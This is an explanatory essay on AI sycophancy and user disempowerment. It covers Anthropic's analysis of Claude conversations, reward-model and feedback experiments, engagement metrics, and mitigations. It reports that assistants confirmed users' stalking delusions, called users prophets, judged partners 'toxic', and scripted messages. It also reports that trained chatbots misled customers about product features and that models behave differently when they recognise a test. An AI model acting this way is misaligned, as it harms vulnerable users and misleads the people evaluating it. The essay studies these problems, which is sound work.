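A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated them. To protect privacy, no person read them.

To check the ratings, one person scored 50 other conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic as feedback, on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because rating everything "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe".

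The researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this test, so it can't show how often Opus raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic. When severe cases are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose 50 conversations in every 100,000 are truly severe, and the model catches 45 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would then flag about 95 conversations, more than half of them by mistake.

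Other errors make the rates too low. In a separate check, the first filter removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### How common was each kind?

The table gives approximate shares of all 1.5 million conversations. The mild and moderate figures come from a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written.

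| What could be distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1.7% | 0.41% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 1.4% | 0.48% | 0.048% | none found |
| Actions | 2.1% | 0.88% | 0.017% | 0.018% |

Actions had the highest rates of mild and moderate potential but the lowest rate of severe potential. Many people ask an assistant what to do or say, but few let it make decisions across their whole lives.

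About one in ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs showed signs of having distorted them, compared with about one in fifty for actions. Sharma and colleagues think the rates in the last column are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. That is likely, but the classifiers behind this column were the least tested, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check them against.

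Vulnerability was the most common amplifying factor, and was severe in about one conversation in 300. Severe attachment appeared in about one in 1,200, severe reliance in one in 2,500 and severe authority projection in one in 3,900. In general, the stronger any of these factors was, the more often a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. However, the same model rated the factors and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, so an emotional conversation could have raised both ratings without one causing the other.

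Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although the figure in Anthropic's chart is nearer 9.5%. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software accounted for about 40% of conversations, so the overall average is a poor guide to the risk for someone asking for marriage advice.

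### What the risky conversations looked like

When a conversation risked distorting beliefs, the assistant had usually endorsed something the user already thought. The next most common problem was false precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody could know. The assistant rarely made things up outright. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches or chance events at work as proof of organised stalking, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it assured users that they were prophets or divine beings.

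In most of these conversations, users made larger claims each time the assistant confirmed the previous one. The same pattern appears in the chat logs of people harmed by delusional spirals, but Sharma and colleagues found it in a random sample, not just among people who had reported harm.

Conversations that risked distorting value judgements or actions were more often stable, though a substantial minority of those about actions escalated. In the conversations about value judgements, Claude most commonly judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Users tended to ask for similar verdicts repeatedly, without moving on to more extreme ones. In the conversations about actions, Claude most often wrote a complete script, usually for a personal relationship. Some users returned after every reply from a romantic interest to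 ask what to send next, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

Some users later regretted sending what Claude had written. They said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Users who had come to believe something false rarely expressed regret, even when the belief had led them to end relationships or lose money.

In nearly all these patterns, users asked for what they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. Anthropic concludes that making Claude less sycophantic would not be enough, because a user can hand over a decision even to an assistant that never flatters them.

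These descriptions are less reliable than the overall rates. To produce them, a language model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. Opus then judged from the descriptions which patterns were common and which escalated. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that descriptions produced by this tool sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. It also warns that the tool will report problems that don't exist if it is asked to find one in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues reduced that second risk by grouping only conversations that had already received a rating for the relevant behaviour.

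### Did users like these conversations?

Claude.ai users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to 563,612 of these conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions.

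The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. This is partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs, and someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. The result for value judgements is also doubtful because the researchers never found a confirmed example of such distortion to test their classifier on.

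Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. A person who thinks the assistant has uncovered a conspiracy has no reason to complain. If a company trains on such ratings, it will therefore reward some harm that users don't notice, as well as penalising some that they do.

The higher approval does not prove that users prefer risky replies, because nobody showed the same user a safer reply to the same message. People who enjoy talking to Claude may give more thumbs-ups and also be more willing to confide in it, which would lead to more risky conversations.

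Timing could also explain some of the difference. The share of thumbs-ups rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose 2% of rated conversations were risky in an early period when 76% of ratings were positive, and 6% were risky in an equally large later period when 84% were positive. Even if users rated risky and ordinary conversations the same within each period, 82% of ratings for risky conversations would be positive overall, compared with 80% for the whole sample. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but they pooled the months, so their comparison doesn't rule out an effect of timing.

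The researchers also found that subjects such as mental health had higher rates of risky conversations in months when those subjects made up more of the sample. This is weak evidence of what users prefer, because any two quantities that both rise over a year tend to be correlated. The researchers say they cannot rule out other explanations.

### Did a reward model favour risky replies?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one possible source of reward, so the researchers also tested a reward model of the kind used to train assistants. This model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

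Opus wrote 3,600 short conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. The researchers kept the 360 that most reliably drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each without that instruction. Opus judged which replies were disempowering, and the researchers used the reward model's scores for best-of-N selection.

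The share of disempowering replies stayed close to its starting rate when the reward model chose from more drafts. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided such replies. The real reward model's share was between theirs.

On some prompts, the preference model did favour the disempowering reply. In one, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by 1 p.m. asks the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that told the user to stop work and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave the same advice but then asked what seemed more doable scored −0.14. If these scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, raters would choose the more commanding reply about 73% of the time.

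The example also shows that a disempowering reply can differ only slightly from an acceptable one. Both replies recommend food, and the first does what a tired person asked. Many people would not call that harmful. Sharma and colleagues also found that the grader had classified some replies inconsistently for no apparent reason, which makes it harder to measure any effect of selection.

### Why the two results differ

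The thumbs data suggest that users reward risky conversations, while the reward model showed no strong preference either way. These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The reward model scored replies to the same message, and that comparison determines the reward tilt. The thumbs ratings came from different people discussing different things, so approval could be higher for risky conversations even if no user would have preferred the risky reply to a safer one.

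The reward model had also learned to score honesty and harmlessness highly, which may have offset a preference for agreement. A user can give a thumbs-up without considering either. The result is also an average over prompts. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on others, and a similar mixture here could leave the overall rate almost unchanged.

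The prompts also differed, because the reward model judged replies in short, invented conversations, while users often gave their ratings after long exchanges about their own lives. The reward model's preferences might be stronger in a conversation where the assistant had already agreed with the user fifty times.

The test therefore gives no sign that optimising for this reward model would make Claude much more disempowering, but optimising for it would mostly leave in place any such tendency Claude already had. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be worse, though nobody has tested that with these conversations.

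### Why did the rate rise during 2025?

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May, which may explain part of the increase. The new models probably don't explain all of it, because the increase continued gradually for months, and a change caused only by new models should have appeared soon after their release.

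Software also made up a shrinking share of rated conversations, while the share about personal subjects grew. This shift cannot fully explain the rise in rates, because they also rose within the highest-risk subjects. Signs of vulnerability also increased, with moderate vulnerability reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its replies, or users may have become more willing to talk about their problems.

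Sharma and colleagues suggest another possibility, that as models improve, fewer people give a thumbs-down for basic mistakes, so risky conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. In Anthropic's data, thumbs-downs fell from about 26% of ratings to about 16%. By a rough calculation, if the only change had been the loss of complaints about ordinary mistakes, the share of risky conversations would have risen by only about an eighth, for example from 4% to 4.5%. That seems too little to explain a sharp rise, unless people also stopped rating routine successes.

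The data cannot separate these causes. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. That could be true even as risky conversations become more common, if people increasingly bring Claude the kinds of problem it is most likely to handle badly.

### Figures from OpenAI and newer figures from Anthropic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress or attachment. The estimates include cases where ChatGPT replied well.

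| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The message figure in the last row uses a broader definition, which includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, the percentages of users amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

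OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives and that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

A newer analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), measured how Claude behaved when people asked for advice. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 6% of those, users asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations, or roughly 0.5% of the filtered sample.

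The sycophancy rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, but relationships were a much more common topic and accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back, and people pushed back most often when discussing relationships. These results agree with the December study about where the risk is greatest, but the two analyses used different definitions, so comparing them can't show whether Claude improved in between.

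### Why rates per conversation and per user are not comparable

OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users with possible symptoms during a week, and the 0.076% for Claude is the share of conversations with severe potential to distort users' beliefs, so the similar figures don't show that the two problems are equally common.

The rate for a single problem depends on whether you count users or messages. OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania is seven times as high per user as per message, because a user counts if they show signs in any conversation that week, even if most of their other messages are ordinary. The rate per user also rises over longer periods, since more people have time to show a sign at least once.

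Harm at the same rate per conversation can affect very different numbers of people. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week and 0.076% of all conversations have severe potential to distort beliefs. If every conversation carried the same risk, about a third of users would have at least one such conversation within a year. If a few people had all of these conversations and no other kind, only 0.076% of users would ever be affected. The true share must lie somewhere in between, and it matters because occasional bad advice to a third of users calls for a different response from constant reinforcement of a few people's delusions.

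Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. They examined each conversation separately, so they cannot say how many people those conversations involve. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to find out. Anthropic has since let teams from Stanford and Oxford each study their own questions using about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, but every study drew a new random sample, so these teams could not follow individual users either.

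## Why do the usual measures miss the harm?

Companies judge their assistants by approval ratings, return visits, finished tasks and test scores. These measures are informative, but they can stay the same or even improve while users are being harmed. A user can follow bad advice, become more confident in a false belief or lose a skill while still clicking thumbs-up, coming back the next day and getting the work done.

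| Measure | What it records | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | Whether a reply pleased or annoyed someone enough to click | Later regret, and the views of people who never click |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two replies people like better | What happens to someone who acts on either reply |
| Daily return rate | Whether people come back | Whether they come back out of need, habit or inability to stop |
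| Session length | How long people keep going | Whether they wanted to go on that long |
| Task completion and speed | Whether the work got done, and how fast | What the user can still do alone |
| Benchmark accuracy | Correct answers to questions with known answers | Advice on questions that have no known answer |
| Single-message safety tests | Whether the reply to one risky message is acceptable | Harm that builds up over many replies |

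Most of the gaps in the last column concern later effects or effects on other people. Anderson and colleagues point out that commercial measures cover one user at a time. If an assistant persuades someone that their partner is to blame for every quarrel, the partner can't rate the conversation. Later outcomes are also hard to trace back to particular replies. By the time a café closes, its owner may have had hundreds of conversations with the assistant and followed only some of its advice.

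Accuracy and safety tests examine the reply but not its effect on the reader. Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, give the example of a manager who asks about an ambiguous decision and gets a fluent, authoritative answer. The answer contains nothing false or forbidden, but it may discourage the manager from asking anyone else. Tests can also miss a behaviour because their questions never trigger it. For this reason, standard benchmarks failed to detect most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' models had learned.

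### How an average can hide harm to a few users

Suppose 98% of an assistant's users approve of 80% of its replies, both before and after an update. The other 2% are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in a manic episode or badly isolated. They used to approve of 60% of replies because the assistant often questioned their plans. After the update, it endorses their bad ideas, and they approve of 95%.

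Overall approval was 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 60%, or 79.6%, before the update and is now 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 95%, or 80.3%. The company's dashboard shows a small improvement, even though the update harmed one user in fifty and helped nobody. If vulnerable users also each leave five times as many ratings as other users, approval rises more, from 78.1% to 81.4%.

Breaking the figures down by group would not help much here. The developer would see approval rise by 35 points among vulnerable users and could easily mistake that for the update's best result. A breakdown reveals harm only if the measure gets worse when people are harmed, and approval may not. On Claude.ai, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had more thumbs-ups than average, and OpenAI's A/B test favoured the sycophantic update that the company withdrew within days.

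### How few affected people a small test contains

A better measure can still fail if few of the people affected take part in the test. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A random test group of 1,000 users would contain one or two of them on average, and would have a 22% chance of containing none. Finding no cases in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 2.4 million people in a product with 800 million users.

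Detecting a change is harder still. Suppose an update raises the rate of attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%, which would affect another 240,000 of those 800 million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need nearly 290,000 people in each group of an A/B test.

A large company can run a test of that size, but academic researchers and staff trying out a new model by hand cannot, so they are likely to miss rare harms however carefully they work. The company would also have to measure attachment, because thumbs-ups don't capture it, whether they come from 1,000 people or 290,000.

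### Why people's behaviour need not show what they want

Judging an assistant by return rates and session lengths relies on the assumption that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. This assumption often fails. A party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips may wish the host would move it. If the host takes the empty bowl as a request for more, refilling it makes matters worse.

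Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this example into a mathematical model of online platforms. In the model, the company running the platform sincerely wants to make users happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed. But the company can observe only what users do, not how happy they are.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a system 2 that thinks about the long run. They treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants. The user goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

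Three other numbers complete the model. An item is worth v to system 2 on average while its interest lasts, and q is the chance after each item that it is still interested. W is what the user would have gained from doing something else in the time. Once system 2 has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until system 1 lets go. This gives

expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

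expected benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the overrun. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform.

Suppose v is 1.4 and W is 1. The table shows four versions of the platform.

| Version | p | q | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.0 |
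| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.67 | 0.80 | 7 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.86 | 7 | 2.8 |

The last two versions produce sessions of the same length, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is the best of the four. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform makes the third version any harder to stop, the user quits for good, so engagement would climb steadily and then drop to zero.

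Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so the real trade-off is less stark. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.4 + 0.8p. The user's benefit then grows from 2 to 3 as sessions lengthen from five items to six. After that it declines, reaching zero at just over ten items, where engagement peaks. This resembles the rise and fall of true quality in the experiments on reward overoptimisation.

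The model describes feeds, which differ from chats in at least one important way. A video site can play the next clip automatically, but a chatbot has to wait for the user to type, which gives system 2 more chances to intervene. An assistant that ends every reply with a tempting offer probably removes some of that protection.

### Why return visits are better evidence than long sessions

In this model, system 2 decides whether to visit at all, so a person who keeps returning has judged, on reflection, that the visits are worth it. This is the best theoretical defence of daily return rate, and it gives a company some reason to prefer that measure to time spent.

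The model also supports OpenAI's argument that people return to what they find useful. If system 1 plays no part, longer sessions also mean happier users. A return visit reflects more experience than a thumbs-up, because someone whose assistant gave them disastrous advice last week may not come back. Companies rarely have a better measure at the same scale, since few users answer surveys.

But the defence depends on system 2 judging well, and sycophancy can mislead system 2 directly. When an assistant's flattery convinces someone that their revolutionary theory of physics is correct, they return every day for reasons that seem excellent to them, not on impulse.

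Dependence raises a different problem because the model treats W, the value of the user's other activities, as fixed. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic assistant made friends seem slightly less satisfying by comparison. If an assistant does this, W falls, and the formula gives each visit a higher net benefit even though the assistant has not improved and the person's life has got worse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out a related feature of addiction, in which past use changes how much someone gains from using or abstaining later.

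The two-minds model doesn't establish how often engagement misleads in practice. For that, the best evidence comes from social media.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people what they said they wanted. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

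In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, for comparison, because an angry feed might only reflect a person's choice to follow angry accounts. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

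The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the recent tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked the political tweets it chose less (by 0.18). Twitter's A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what people valued, particularly in politics.

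Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and re-ranked them by what that person said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can correct for impulsive clicks but not for a considered wish to hear that they are right, which is the more serious problem for an AI assistant.

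The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Some other studies have found that feed algorithms cause no lasting change in political attitudes, so the shift in feelings may have been brief. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter). They also treat engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's stated values, and they trace the feed's misalignment to conflicts within engagement itself. None of these effect sizes carries over to assistants, which write a new reply for each user, whereas a feed only selects from other people's posts.

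### Tests of reliance and of whole conversations

Since 2025, developers have added tests for harms that older measures miss. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reported that OpenAI, after finding that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, decided to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety testing.

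The first results show how much the older checks had missed. In October 2025, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of the emotional-reliance cases, compared with 50% for the previous version, which people had been using for about two months. For psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, the figure rose from 27% to 92%, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

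These percentages describe the test cases, which may not resemble everyday conversations. Automated graders produced them by comparing replies with OpenAI's list of desired behaviours, so a model can improve its score by following the list more closely even if the list is wrong. The test can't show whether the list is wrong because it doesn't examine how the behaviours affect users.

Anthropic tests whole conversations. Its policy experts describe a person, including their aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that person. A conversation passes only if the assistant behaves appropriately throughout. The figures below cover suicide and self-harm and come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The last two columns compare the model on its own, as outside developers get it, with the model on Claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions.

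| Model | Acceptable replies to single risky messages, model alone | Acceptable conversations, model alone | Acceptable conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.7% | 54% | not offered |

Anyone who saw only the single-message scores would think the problem was nearly solved. Part of the gap arises because a long conversation has more chances to fail. If 0.7% of replies were unacceptable and failures were independent, 87% of conversations with 20 replies would pass. The pass rate would fall to 60% only at about 73 replies. Unless the test conversations were that long, the later replies must have been worse, the situations harder or the grading stricter. The two tests use different messages and different standards,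 so we can't tell from the table how much each factor contributed.

The third column has margins of error of 9 to 14 points, too wide to rank the models. Changes to the test also move the scores. In July, Anthropic reported a 96% pass rate for Claude Fable 5 on Claude.ai, and in September the figure was 100%.

The difference between the last two columns matters more for users. A set of instructions raised Fable 5.1's pass rate from 60% to 94%, so a score for the model may not describe the app someone is using. Another company's companion app could have a pass rate much closer to 60% if its developer doesn't add similar protection, as Anthropic urges developers to do.

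### What the scores leave out

A pass rate also doesn't show how an assistant succeeds or fails. When Anthropic's experts read conversations with Claude Opus 5, they found that its replies to people at risk were often too long. While trying to persuade someone to seek help, it sometimes validated their fears about doing so. The experts also found that Opus 5 was less likely than its predecessor to promise that it would always be there, an improvement that bears on dependence. Anthropic's reviewers noted that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

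Later models have not clearly closed the gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, describes the model's results on mental health as comparable to those of Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from actual use and from people trying to provoke failures. It also reports gains in cases where the danger lies in the wider context and no single request is explicit. Testing on real requests is clearly better than testing on invented ones, but a comparison with an older model doesn't establish how often the new one still fails.

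These tests concentrate on emergencies, so an assistant could pass all of them and still tell the user with the café plan to trust their instincts. Sycophancy needs its own tests, and outside researchers have produced several. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) listed seven as of August 2025, including one for multi-turn conversations.

Support for users' autonomy is harder to score. Economides and colleagues suggest judging whether a reply leaves people better able to think and decide for themselves. An ordinary safety test could pass both replies in one of their examples, where a user assumes that someone acted out of malice. One reply accepts the assumption and recommends confronting the person, while the other acknowledges the user's feelings, allows for other explanations and leaves the decision to the user.

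They propose scripted scenarios, AI judges, expert panels that rate psychological impact instead of preference, and questionnaires that follow users over time. Their paper contains no data or finished benchmark. A judge scoring responses for autonomy could also be wrong about what helps, since some people, like the overwhelmed user who had not eaten, just want a decision. An assistant trained to score well on autonomy might learn to answer every question with another question.

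### Do the scores predict harm to real users?

A good score on any of these tests is a reason to expect better behaviour in similar conversations, but how that behaviour affects people is much less certain. Economides and colleagues say that data on users' actual outcomes are still essential for checking such measures. Anderson and colleagues say that developers rarely collect those data.

Simulated users are one reason to doubt the scores. A model that plays a suicidal person follows a script and never gets tired, feels embarrassed or recovers. It might push the assistant harder than most people would, which would make the assistant look more harmful than it is, or it might miss how a real conversation changes gradually over several weeks.

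Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. An analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit covers many kinds of misconduct and was not designed to measure users' well-being, so the 43% may not apply to conversations about self-harm. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in tests.

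Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution to its account of the model's alignment tests, explaining that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Independent tests are a partial check, but they tend to lag behind releases. *DelusionEval*, for instance, tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

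The most direct way to check a measure would be to randomly assign users to versions of an assistant that score differently on it, then ask them weeks later how they are doing. If the better-scoring version left people better off, that would be some reason to trust the measure. Companies already have the means to run this experiment. In 2025, Georgetown Law's technologists asked whether any company had run A/B tests of more and less sycophantic behaviour to see the effect on growth and retention, and whether any had compared short sessions with long ones that draw on memory.

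The number of people a study needs depends on the harm. The drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks was small, but about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. For a rare harm such as a delusion, a company would need hundreds of thousands of people. It would also have to contact those who had stopped using the product, because someone in hospital doesn't appear in the return rate.

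## What reduces the amplification, and at what cost?

Better measures can show a developer where the harm is, but to remove it, the developer has to change the reward, the feedback behind it, the model or the product. Some governments now require changes to the product.

### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

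λ = log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β, or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing responses and among corrections. If agreement always earns 0.5 more than correction, m₁ ÷ m₀ equals exp(0.5β), so λ is 0.5 whatever the optimisation pressure. In the muscle example, the assistant then agrees 30% of the time after training, just as it did before. Without the penalty, training at β = 4 would have raised that to 76%.

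This policy is closer to what ordinary RLHF would have produced than any other policy that doesn't increase agreement. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, so training still favours a clear response over a rambling one.

When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty λ depends on the pressure β. In the earlier case, agreement earns 1, one correction in a hundred earns 3 and the rest earn 0. The formula gives a λ of 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 3 it gives zero, because training already reduces agreement without a penalty.

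Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds only the average agreement rate steady. Suppose agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction on half the prompts and 0.5 less on the other half, and the base policy agrees 30% of the time on both. At β = 2, a single penalty of about 0.1 keeps the average at 30%, but the assistant agrees 49% of the time on the first half and 11% on the second.

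The penalty stops sycophancy from growing in this stage of training but doesn't reduce the sycophancy already present. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, nearly all the sycophancy was present before preference training, so there would be little growth to prevent. A developer could set a larger penalty to push agreement below its starting rate, but this would move the model further from what the reward otherwise favours.

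The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers some encouragement. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which considerations a chatbot had raised in a conversation. The model matched human raters 79% of the time, while the humans matched each other 73% of the time, and its ratings of flattery and agreement also tracked theirs. But the study did not train a model against these ratings, and a model trained that way might learn forms of endorsement that the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that suit the user. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, which nobody knows in the café example.

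Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira's group has not tested whether its own minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Changing who gives feedback, and when

Shapira and colleagues offer an untested conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts. It suggests having other people rate the responses, but this would not help with misconceptions that most people hold. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar problem with tired or strained raters. If they all work under the same conditions, they may all develop the same bias, and checking whether they agree would not reveal it.

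The evidence is better for asking people for feedback later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on two kinds of feedback. A language model played a customer who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. In one version, the simulated customer judged the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the other, it judged the chatbot after deciding whether to buy and seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement.

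With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell, because the chatbot learned to claim features the products lacked. With feedback after the outcome, both satisfaction and real value rose. The researchers then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated them from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. A purchase was worth −1 if it failed the requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement cheaply, and buying nothing was worth 0. Regret is the rate at which buyers chose to return their purchases.

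| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Value of choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Honesty lowered immediate approval by only 0.05 points here. However, participants chose from a short list of questions and received prepared answers, and a product's resolution is easy to check. To apply the method to the café, a developer would need a model that could simulate a year of trading. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead, as long as it runs without access to what the chatbot said. But a simulation that overestimates how well cafés do would still reward bad advice.

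The effect on a separate test of sycophancy was small. The original model scored 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with simulated outcomes.

Developers can also replace people's approval with written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses against a list of principles, and its judgements are used as training data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that, in early studies, feedback from AI judges worked about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, and cost much less. Shapira and colleagues consider their theory a reason to try such methods, since the bias they describe comes from human preferences.

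Good benchmark results don't establish that AI judges reduce sycophancy. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the simulated customer was an AI judge, and the chatbot still learned to mislead it. xAI also used AI judges for Grok 4.1, which was more sycophantic than Grok 4. What the judge rewards and what information it has when it decides probably matter more than whether it is human. The training also reflects the preferences of whoever writes the principles. One variant extracts the principles from people's past choices, which could bring back the preference for agreement that the method was meant to avoid.

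### Training a model to resist pressure

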